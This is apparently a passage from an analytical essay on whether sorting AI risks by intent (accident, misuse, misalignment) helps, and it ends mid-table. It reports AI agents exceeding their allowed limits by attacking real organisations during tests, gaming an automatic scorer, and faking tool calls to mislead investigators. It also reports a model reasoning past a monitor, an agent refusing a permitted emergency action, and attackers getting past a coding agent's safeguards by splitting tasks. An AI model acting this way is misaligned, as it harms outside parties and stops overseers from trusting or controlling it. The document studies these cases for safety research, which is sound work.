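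Even a careful developer could miss the problem. On average, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but their score for discrimination rose by 0.18. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the misbehaviour varies from question to question. A model's internal activity after reading only the question, measured before the harmful fine-tuning, could help to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. They also tried several training schedules, but none convincingly improved the model's behaviour elsewhere while letting it learn the narrow task equally well.

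### Poisoned training data

These experiments suggest a way for a malicious person to cause misalignment. In data poisoning, an attacker slips harmful material into a developer's training data. For example, someone could add reckless financial advice to a dataset that the company behind the pharmacy's chatbot later buys and uses to fine-tune its model. If the model becomes reckless on other subjects too, the chatbot might give innocent customers dangerous medical answers long after the attack.

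Shah and colleagues include bad training data among the causes of misalignment, so the chatbot would count as misaligned under their definition. But the harm began with a malicious person who may never have used the chatbot. A careless supplier who included the same advice by accident would have produced the same model. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which training on individually harmless examples, such as statements of aesthetic taste, caused emergent misalignment. Even a careful supplier might therefore cause a model to become misaligned.

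However, the fine-tuning experiments didn't involve real attackers. Betley and colleagues trained only on insecure code. An attacker would probably control only a small part of a developer's data, so the effect might be much weaker or not appear at all.

A developer can do a lot about poisoned data without knowing who is responsible. It can screen the data before training and test the finished model on subjects that the data didn't cover. Where customers can fine-tune a model on their own data, Shah and colleagues suggest that the developer could have staff examine the data first, or could add examples of harmless behaviour to it. Repairing the model afterwards seems harder. The researchers who had fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data adjusted its internal activity to make it more honest, which reduced misaligned answers from 40.7 percent to between 20 and 25 percent.

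Intent does affect how far the developer can trust its tests. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which some remedies only hid the problem, so that models passed standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts. A careless supplier would produce such a model only by chance, but a saboteur could try to produce one that misbehaves in a context the developer is unlikely to test.

### Intent as one of seven dimensions

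The poisoned chatbot doesn't fit well into any scheme that gives each risk one label. Chin's seven dimensions suit it better because they separate whether anyone intended the harm from whether a person or an AI system carries it out. The table lists the measures he attaches to each value.

| Dimension | Value | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Customer identity checks; disrupting malicious use; model security; cybersecurity; structured arguments that safeguards against misuse are adequate; regulation as a dual-use technology |
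| Intent | Unintentional | Better accountability; analysis of the causes of incidents |
| Competency | Competent | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Competency | Incompetent | Creating trustworthy AI |
| Entity | Humans | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Entity | AI | AI that doesn't act as an agent; visibility into agents; rules for governing agents |
| Entity | Both | Frameworks for cooperation between people and AI |
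| Polarity | Single agent | None of its own |
| Polarity | Many agents | Maps of how agents interact; shared infrastructure for agents; analysis of threats from groups of agents |
| Linearity | Linear | Traditional risk management |
| Linearity | Non-linear | Hazard analysis of whole systems; policies informed by structure; regulation of structural constraints and dependencies |
| Reach | Internalized | None of its own |
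| Reach | Externalized | Impact assessments; attention to effects on outsiders; design of better incentives |
| Order | First-order | None of its own |
| Order | Second-order | Evaluation in real-world use |

"Competency" is whether an AI system causes harm by succeeding at something people don't want or by failing at something they do want. "Order" is whether the harm is a direct effect or a later one, as when automation causes mass unemployment, which then causes political unrest.

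Intent is much more informative about some risks than others. Chin classifies an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalized and first-order. Looking up these seven values gives eight different measures, six of which come from intent. A reasonable profile for the colluding pricing agents would be unintentional, competent, AI, many agents, non-linear, externalized and first-order. That gives fifteen measures, only two of which come from intent.

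Counting measures this way is crude, because some entries are much broader than others, and "creating trustworthy AI" is more of an aim than a safeguard. Several would also fit under more than one value. Better accountability would presumably discourage deliberate misuse as well as carelessness, and cybersecurity can help against a misaligned system that nobody meant to build. Still, the contrast between the two cases is large, and it makes sense, because a developer can try to identify and refuse a malicious person who needs a model's help. If a risk is labelled "unintentional", the developer learns only that there is no such person to look for.

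Chin uses the dimensions to find safeguards that apply broadly, then maps each risk as a chain of events to find more specific ones. For weapons attacks, the chain runs from a model with dangerous capabilities, through the release of a weapon, to mass injury and death. A planner who begins with intent therefore still has to work out where in the chain someone could intervene.

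## Whose intent counts when an AI agent does the harm?

Suppose the pharmacy replaces its chatbot with an agent that can read email and look up records, and the agent sends a list of customers' prescriptions to a stranger. Several parties may have contributed. The developer trained the agent not to give up on a task, the pharmacy told it to answer suppliers promptly, an employee asked it to sort out an unpaid invoice, and an outsider may have emailed a request for the list. The agent may also have concluded on its own that sending the list was the quickest way to settle the invoice. Anyone classifying this case by intent has to decide whose intent counts and then find out what it was.

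### Coding the intent behind 1,725 risks

MIT researchers have tried to record intent on a large scale in *The AI risk repository*, working from written descriptions of risks rather than from incidents. The March 2026 edition covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is unexpected, and "other" if the description doesn't make clear which. A separate code records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.

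The researchers could code 1,480 of the risks. They classed 35 percent as intentional and 35 percent as unintentional, which leaves about 30 percent unclear. The 2024 edition gave a similar split for the centralisation of power, with 35 percent intentional, 33 percent unintentional and 31 percent other. This split is unsurprising, because one company may set out to dominate a market, another may come to dominate it by selling a better product, and many writers predict that power will become concentrated without saying whether anyone is trying to concentrate it. The figures describe how people write about the risk, so a policymaker can't use them to estimate how often the concentration of power is deliberate.

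The rule also stretches the word "intentional", because people often expect things they don't want. If a pharmacy chain automates its shops and expects to lay off staff, the layoffs count as intentional even if the owners regret them. Each risk also gets only one value for intent, so a coder can't record that an outsider wanted the harm and the user didn't. The researchers haven't tested whether outside coders would reach the same answers, and they acknowledge that having two people code every risk would have reduced errors.

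### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Real incidents come with far more evidence than a line in a document, but that evidence doesn't always settle whose intent counts. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI was the developer, the operator and in effect the user. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the agents could do, but it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

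METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

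No human wanted the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as both misaligned and unintended, a byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. These descriptions are compatible because "unintended" refers to what OpenAI wanted and "misaligned" to how the agents behaved.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on for the sake of its goal. METR likewise found that the agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. These findings contradict an earlier report by Fortune (2026), from late July, that the AI hadn't known it was hacking. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the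 agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the employee may well have been right about the motive.

Investigators still disagree about what the agents were trying to do, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares the main accounts. Hugging Face concluded that the agent had inferred that solutions to the test were on the company's servers and tried to cheat. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had already worked out their flags by cheating, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they did it. OpenAI agrees that this belief kept many agents going, but says the search for solutions online was also a primary driver. The accounts may fit different agents, or the same agents at different times.

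The best remedy depends partly on the agents' motive. If they attacked Hugging Face to get solutions, removing the solutions from the site would have taken away their reason to attack. If they attacked to learn about the scorer, telling them that it didn't check their methods would have been more effective, although that would also have told them that cheating worked.

Some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. One hesitated because nobody had asked it to attack a real company, but continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. It was much like an agent hijacked by a prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another agent in the same tests instead of an outsider.

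Perhaps no one ever formed the intention to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) argues that the incident grew out of several kinds of misbehaviour, some fairly minor, that built up over many thousands of runs. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes an experiment that reproduced only the first step. Agents that couldn't finish their task asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them, which an agent can do without wanting to attack anyone.

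Many of OpenAI's remedies work regardless of the agents' intent. OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly, and now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) whenever they use tools in training or tests. It had not run such monitoring on these tests, but later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

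Other remedies depend on why the agents misbehaved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is therefore training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task seems impossible. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions, because the agents had taken on goals from one another. OpenAI identified both measures by studying the conditions in which the agents went wrong, and would not have arrived at them from the word "misalignment" alone.

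### Anthropic's test breaches and the espionage campaign

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Anthropic wanted to measure the models' abilities, and the models were trying to complete their tests. No human wanted the harm in this case either, but the people who set up the tests were partly at fault.

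Reading the models' reasoning might not have helped much in this case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Anthropic found its monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. They are from the UK AI Security Institute, which had a similar incident that month. They recommend making test environments secure enough that a model could not do harm outside them even if it tried, and using other AI systems to monitor the tests.

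People clearly did intend harm in a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state tried to spy on about thirty organisations using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers had told the model that it was carrying out defensive tests for a security company, and had split the work into tasks that looked innocent on their own. The attackers wanted the harm, Anthropic didn't, and the model may not have detected it. Anthropic closed the accounts, notified victims and improved its detection of such campaigns. It also urged developers to share information about threats and defenders to use AI themselves.

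This case counts as misuse because the attackers intended the harm. Knowing their intent isn't enough to choose a safeguard, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests can't refuse one it doesn't recognise as harmful. A developer who looks across a whole series of requests is more likely to notice the pattern.

### Four tests for misalignment

Researchers have proposed several ways to decide when the AI system itself is at fault. Shah and colleagues ask whether the system acted "knowingly" against its developer's intent. This test is fairly easy to meet, because the system must have been able in principle to predict the harm but need not have thought about it at the time.

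In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) classify harm by whether the agent's situation is benign and whether the agent is working reliably, which an observer might check without knowing what the agent intends. They call the harm misuse if someone gives the agent malicious input or corrupts it through training, and malfunction if the agent lacks the necessary ability or part of the surrounding system breaks down. They call it misalignment if a reliable agent causes harm in a benign situation. In one of their examples, an agent that summarises patient records for a busy hospital sends the records to an outside service to save time.

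These conditions are harder to check than they look. Chen and colleagues also describe an agent that may open an emergency door only to protect human life. When a man trapped by a fire asks it to open the door, it replies that it isn't permitted to. They class this as a malfunction caused by limited ability, but someone who saw only the refusal couldn't tell whether the agent had misunderstood its rules or given rules priority over the man's life. They also class emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, as misuse. That label would be odd if a careless supplier's data made the pharmacy's chatbot reckless, since nobody would have misused anything.

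Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, study what they call unintended behaviour in agents that operate a computer. It has to meet four criteria:

- It departs from what the user wanted, which an evaluator may have to infer from an incomplete instruction.
- It arises from benign instructions in a benign environment, without any manipulation by an attacker.
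- It is unsafe, and not merely useless.
- It is more than a general mistake, because the agent takes deliberate steps towards the harmful outcome.

"Unintended" here refers to the user's intent, while the last criterion is about the agent's. For example, a user asks an agent to set up a restricted account, and the agent misreads the instruction and changes the login settings for the whole machine, thinking this is part of its task. This meets the criteria because the agent planned the change, whereas an agent that means to click "Save" and hits "Delete" has only made a mistake. But Shah and colleagues might well call the login change a mistake too, since the agent didn't necessarily know it was doing harm.

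Jones and colleagues searched for such behaviour with a program that repeatedly reworded ordinary tasks while keeping them harmless. They obtained harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku on up to 72.5 percent of their starting variations for operating-system tasks. Because the program searched for wordings that would produce harmful behaviour, this figure is not an estimate of how often the model causes harm in normal use. It does show that serious harm can occur when nobody, including the user, wants it.

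*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome alone. A person's intention may mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the person would have endorsed. Someone who chooses among these after the harm can describe almost any harm as unintended, and so call almost any failure misalignment. Großmann therefore wants the intention fixed beforehand, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers later caused great harm, a test based on outcomes would classify that system as misaligned in retrospect, even though it had done just what people wanted.

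The table applies the four tests to the cases above. The labels are inferences from the definitions, since none of these works classifies all three cases.

| Case | Shah and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | Großmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Misalignment | Misalignment, or misuse if training caused it | Unintended behaviour, except perhaps where other agents urged them on | Misaligned with limits OpenAI had set beforehand |
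| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Misalignment or mistake, depending on what the model knew | Malfunction, if the faulty set-up caused it | Unintended behaviour, if the reasoning shows a plan | Depends on the limits Anthropic had set beforehand |
| Espionage campaign | Misuse | Misuse | Outside the definition, because the users were malicious | Misaligned with the developer's rules but not with the users' wishes |

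The tests agree most on the espionage campaign, where people wanted the harm, and least on Anthropic's misconfigured tests, where nobody did. Großmann's test is useful for the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had shown its intention before anything went wrong, by cutting the agents off from the internet. But his test requires someone to choose whose intention counts, and in the espionage campaign the developer and the users wanted opposite things.

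### Testing what a model knew

Ascribing intent to a model requires evidence that it could foresee a result and that its actions depended on that result, but it doesn't require showing that the model is conscious. A model that intends a result should try another route when the first is blocked, and abandon a route that no longer leads to that result. OpenAI's agents fit this description fairly well. They tried many ways to fool the scorer, and METR attributes the later drop in attacks on Hugging Face partly to the lack of anything useful for fooling it. Many runs had also ended by then, so the drop alone is not clear evidence.

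During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, it described the people it was attacking as "personas", or simulated characters in the exercise. If it attacked only because it believed they were simulated, the case looks like a mistake.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by changing what the model had been told. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it couldn't hurt anyone, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

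After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task instead, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its belief that the maintainer was simulated can't fully explain the attacks, because it also attacked in conditions where, if asked, it would have said the maintainer was real.

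Five of the other six models in this experiment showed the same gap between answers and actions, while the sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. For some of the five, the gap largely disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect that its training favoured completing tasks, but they didn't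 have enough information about the training to check this.

In these findings, whether a model did harm "knowingly" depends on how the word is defined. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, Mythos 5 probably did know, because it could predict the harm when asked. But depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs where models attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Someone who took "knowingly" to mean that the model had thought about the harm would have to classify many of these attacks as mistakes.

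Different motives can also produce the same behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't go through with an attack, they recorded the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
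| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record, but GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were removed. Großmann makes the same point more generally, noting that a misaligned system may fail to cause harm.

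Even the stated reasons may be misleading. Newer Anthropic models often identified the challenges as a possible test of alignment, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of its runs, and it might behave differently if it treated them as real. Jones and colleagues call an agent's written reasoning an "imperfect proxy" for its goals, because that reasoning doesn't always include what drives the agent's behaviour.

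Agents can also tamper with the evidence. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it studied contained tool calls that an agent had wholly or partly faked. The agents didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, which consistently described the aim as fooling the automatic scorer. In a human suspect, the same tampering would suggest an attempt to hide guilt from investigators. The fakes that METR noticed were small tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

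The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, ideally with help from independent researchers. Such investigations would be expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 in computing credits on the Hugging Face case and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. The pharmacy could not investigate its own agent this way, but it could find out within minutes whether the agent's job required permission to email customers' records.

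## Which scheme points research at the right problems?

Researchers also use lists of risks to decide what to study, so a list that obscures an important problem could set research back by years. The 2016 agenda is the obvious candidate, because misuse was outside its scope and AI companies later had to work hard to prevent it.

### What it cost to leave out misuse

A student who took "AI safety" in the agenda's title literally might have concluded that stopping criminals belonged to another field. There was also little research on the abuse of AI. Amodei and colleagues cited six works on attacks against machine learning systems but only one on people using such systems to do harm, an open letter about autonomous weapons. If more researchers had studied abuse in 2016, developers might have been better prepared when the public got access to powerful chat models.

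On the other hand, research on attacks was already doing well under the name of security. For years before 2016, researchers had been publishing on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model go wrong. Some of that work later proved useful against jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues say the basic defence is the same for both: find inputs that fool the model, then train it to handle them correctly. Researchers used this on image classifiers before chat models. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the agenda, still worked on misuse. Both contributed to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long 2018 report, as did Yampolskiy.

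The narrow scope may even have helped. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems "ready for experimentation today", and few misuse problems were ready in 2016, when the criminal they imagined still had to train his own system. Sorting by point of intervention would have had the same difficulty, because a machine learning engineer had hardly anywhere to intervene against misuse.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, found that the number of safety papers had grown since 2016. Words connected with two of the agenda's five problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, were prominent in the abstracts, but so were "adversarial" and "attack". The review attributes part of the growth to the spread of deep learning, which would have happened without the agenda.

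Comparing the five problems with similar accident problems that the agenda didn't mention would give better evidence. If research on the five grew faster after 2016, the agenda probably helped. To find out whether it also drew researchers away from misuse, someone could check whether those who cited it changed subject afterwards. The citations in early papers on jailbreak defences would show how much the designers of those defences took from security research. If they took a lot, the omission probably did little harm.

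One criticism suggests that security researchers were not working on quite the right problem. In a later research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) complained that most research on attacks allowed the attacker to make only very small changes to an input, such as altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Real attackers have no such limit, and someone writing a jailbreak can type anything. Safety researchers worried about misuse might have chosen a more realistic problem, but this is a guess. The omission probably did little harm to research on attacks against models, and rather more to research on spotting malicious users, where much less work had been done.

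### An agenda sorted by research task

Hendrycks and colleagues, including Steinhardt and John Schulman from the 2016 group, sorted their agenda by what researchers need to do. Each of its four areas can include both accidental and deliberate harm.

| Area | Task | Nobody wants the harm | Somebody is trying to exploit the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Make models withstand hazards | Trading programs overreact to an unusual market | An attacker disguises malware to get past a detector |
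| Monitoring | Identify hazards | A model is too confident about an unfamiliar case | A user seeks help with a cyberattack |
| Alignment | Give models objectives that reflect human values | A website maximises clicks and its users become addicted | Another AI system exploits errors in the measure of success |
| Systemic safety | Reduce dangers in the model's surroundings | Leaders misread a crisis | Hackers take over a model through insecure software |

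Jailbreaks fit in at least three of these areas, though the word was not yet in common use for chat models. They belong under robustness because the attacker designs an input to make the model fail. They belong under monitoring because the developer wants to detect malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that malicious users would keep inventing new tricks, since familiar ones are easier to catch. They also wanted monitoring to find dangerous abilities that a model's designers don't know about. They predicted that a carefully prompted model might one day explain how to build a bomb, and proposed finding such abilities early and training the model to forget them. Jailbreaks also belong under systemic safety, because AI that repairs insecure software would leave a hacker with less to attack, even with a jailbroken model's help.

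So researchers had a category for jailbreaks more than a year before ChatGPT's release. That seems to favour sorting by task, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also credits with a wider scope than the 2016 agenda. But Hendrycks and colleagues had five more years of experience and had seen what large language models could do, so they might well have included misuse under any scheme.

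Sorting by task is similar to sorting by point of intervention, but not identical. A classifier that screens the pharmacy chatbot's answers and a pharmacist who reviews large orders both do monitoring, but in different places and under different people's control. The 2021 agenda also concentrates on tasks for machine learning researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues blame competitive pressure for unsafe design choices in Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. But under systemic safety, they propose research on AI tools that improve cybersecurity and help leaders make decisions, which would have done little about the pressure on Boeing. They leave policy, privacy, fairness and ethics to others, though they say they strongly support that work. Amodei and colleagues said almost the same in 2016.

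### A driver who could have stopped the car

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the five problems from 2016 with real failures. One was a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck. The system hadn't distinguished the truck's white side from the sky. It gave no warning and didn't brake.

The car already had a safeguard against faulty vision in the driver, who could have overridden the system at any time but didn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed his over-reliance on automation among the causes. It also found that the car's method of checking his attention, which relied on his use of the steering wheel, was ineffective. A reader of the 2016 agenda might instead blame distributional shift and look for a vision system that copes better with unusual scenes.

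Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers focused too much on what the developer controls, such as the objective and the training, and too little on how people use a system and its safeguards. They want researchers to study engineering practice, test their categories against real cases and consult the people whom a system affects. Their criticism is a good one of the five problems, none of which covers an inattentive driver, but a weaker one of the word "accident", since a car that lets its driver stop paying attention is poorly designed. Sorting by point of intervention would at least have put the driver on the list, but someone could still have counted the driver as a safeguard without checking whether drivers really do take over.

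Raji and Dobbe also object that the 2016 agenda assumes designers mean well and are surprised by side effects. This objection applies directly to sorting by intent. They point to a lawsuit against Netflix over the exposure of subscribers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. If a company knowingly accepts such a harm to improve its product, the harm is neither an accident nor misuse by a user.

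These few cases show that a system can have a recognised technical safeguard and still fail because of how people use it. They were chosen to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how often such failures happen.

### What Google DeepMind left out

Shah and colleagues' 2025 plan also has gaps, since it sets aside two of its four areas, mistakes and structural risks. But the plan lists all four, so the gaps are at least easy to see.

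They trust ordinary safety engineering to prevent severe mistakes, and they argue that few settings allow a handful of non-hostile actions to cause a catastrophe. They admit two exceptions. The first is an AI system that does scientific research and invents something dangerous without realising it. Such a system might have developed "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules, if scientists had not already warned of the dangers. The second is military use, where competition may lead armies to deploy a system despite the risk.

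These are large exceptions. A major part of Shah and colleagues' remedy for mistakes is to make AI systems more capable, which would let the systems foresee more dangers but also invent more dangerous things. The researchers suggest not using AI at all in extreme situations, and note that American and Chinese leaders have affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Avoiding AI in such situations would work if armies complied, but an army that fears falling behind has a strong reason not to. The remedy for military mistakes therefore depends on reducing competitive pressure, which is a structural problem and so also outside the plan.

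Shah and colleagues give better reasons for leaving out structural risks. One company's technical plan can't create new institutions, and people may have to decide through political debate what counts as a solution. They also expect progress on alignment to help, because regulators could then require models to follow rules that are hard to state precisely.

Less convincingly, they say structural risks develop slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract them. Elsewhere in the plan, they assume that AI may speed up research so much that people have very little time to notice problems and react. If that happened, a structural risk such as losing control to AI systems might develop fairly quickly.

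Sorting by intent didn't require these omissions. A company that sorted risks by point of intervention could just as easily leave out hospitals, courts and legislators because it doesn't control them.

### What researchers publish

Counts of published papers give some idea of which areas have had little research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides the most recent counts. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. It found 2,182 safety papers in total, with the annual number rising from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The table shows some of the subjects with the most and fewest papers.

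| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Policy and governance | 21 | 1.0% |
| Safety of several interacting AI systems | 19 | 0.9% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 0.8% |
| Scheming and deception by models | 14 | 0.6% |
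| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risks | 1 | Under 0.1% |

Red-teaming, which includes the search for jailbreaks, is now the second-largest subject, so any discouragement from the 2016 agenda didn't last.

Sorting by intent would draw attention to the shortage of work on structural risks. Papers on policy and interacting systems, together with six on strategy and forecasting, make up only about 2 percent of the total. But it would hide the shortage of work on control, because it would group that work under misalignment with hundreds of papers on alignment training. Sorting by point of intervention would reveal the shortage in control, since it separates training a model from monitoring and restricting it afterwards. Neither scheme would single out biological risks, which are defined by the kind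 of harm.

A low count of papers on a subject doesn't prove that researchers neglect it. Silva gives each paper only one main subject, so a paper that uses interpretability to monitor a model may count only as interpretability. A count of conference papers also misses much of the work that companies and institutes publish themselves, including many tests for dangerous capabilities. And some research on biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish.

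Silva's main concern is racial harm, which the classification mostly places under ethics. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentions Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this partly results from the definitions, but a separate check of the vocabulary in 254 papers focused on race found only three that describe the harm in terms of safety. Some of the race-focused papers report that filters for toxic language, and even alignment training, harm speakers of African American English. A planner who sorts risks by point of intervention could easily miss harm caused by a safeguard, because the safeguard would be listed only as a solution.

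In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) used keywords to search papers from leading AI conferences for research on deskilling, the loss of abilities through reliance on AI, and on addiction to AI systems. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, only 10 dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. They found none on deskilling and two on addiction, though a keyword search can miss papers that use other terms.

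Suppose the pharmacy's staff let the chatbot check every dose and slowly forget how to do it themselves. Nobody wants this, and the chatbot may be working perfectly. Shah and colleagues leave out similar worries, such as AI companions that distract people from real relationships, because they class them as structural risks. Sorting by point of intervention would do better if it led someone to ask whether the pharmacist could still catch a wrong dose. The chatbot's designers could also have it prompt staff to work out some doses themselves, much like the "critical AI feedback" that Chalkidis and Søgaard recommend.

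Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why research effort goes elsewhere: legal requirements, companies' commercial interests, how easy a harm is to identify, the attraction of quick results, and industry's influence over academic research. They say the list rests heavily on their own impressions. If they are right, changing the classification would have limited effect. Amodei and colleagues also chose problems partly because experiments on them could start straight away. That is a sensible way to begin, but it tends to favour harms that are easy to measure.

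Lack of data is another obstacle. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. These findings support Raji and Dobbe's complaint with much broader evidence than their few cases. So does Silva's finding that only 0.8 percent of safety papers drew on systems in use.

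Sorting by point of intervention would expose this gap, because it gives the period after release its own entries. Sorting by intent would miss it, since accidents and misuse both happen before and after release. But outside researchers could do little about the gap without records of how people use these systems, which the companies don't share. The gap is especially wide for businesses that build products on another company's model, as the pharmacy did. These businesses often have to add their own safeguards, and Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many do so or how well the safeguards work.

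## Which scheme assigns responsibility better?

When a customer uses a pharmacy's chatbot to poison a relative, "Who is responsible?" can mean who deserves blame for the death or who should have to prevent similar deaths. The poisoner deserves most of the blame, because he wanted his relative dead. But a legislator who wants fewer deaths would give the job of preventing them to the pharmacy, which can check large orders, or to the developer, which can filter the chatbot's answers, even if neither did anything wrong.

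Intent therefore matters mainly for blame, while control over a safeguard matters mainly for the duty to prevent harm. Neglecting that duty can also justify blame, so a pharmacy that ignores its duty to check large orders deserves some blame too.

### Degrees of fault

Courts recognise several grounds for holding people liable for a harm, ranging from wanting it to no fault at all.

| Ground | Meaning | At the pharmacy | Usual label |
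|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Wanting the harm, or knowing it is practically certain | A customer gets the lethal dose in order to kill | Misuse |
| Recklessness | Knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway, without good reason | The manager knows the chatbot has given lethal doses and leaves it on to save money | Accident |
| Negligence | Not taking reasonable care, whether or not one noticed the risk | The manager never has anyone test the chatbot | Accident |
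| Strict liability | Having to pay even without any fault | The chatbot's supplier tested it carefully and still has to compensate the victim | Accident |

Dividing harms into accidents and misuse groups the last three rows together, although most people would judge the reckless manager much more harshly than the careful supplier. Much of the argument over the word "accident" was about this problem. Sorting by point of intervention doesn't separate these cases either, because the missing safeguard is in the same place whether or not the manager knew about the danger.

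The top row can also include people who did not want the harm, because American law treats people who know that a harm is practically certain as if they had wanted it. Courts usually reserve this rule for harm to a particular person or a small group, since otherwise everyone who built a motorway would count as intending the deaths on it. A developer whose model answers billions of requests can be practically certain that some will lead to harm, but because of this limit its case normally falls under the middle rows and depends on how much care it took.

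### A taxonomy with a place for indifference

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) fill part of this gap by classifying risks to whole societies according to accountability, meaning whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted as a group, and whether they acted deliberately. An analyst answers five questions in order and stops at the first "no".

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no | Example |
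|---|---|---|
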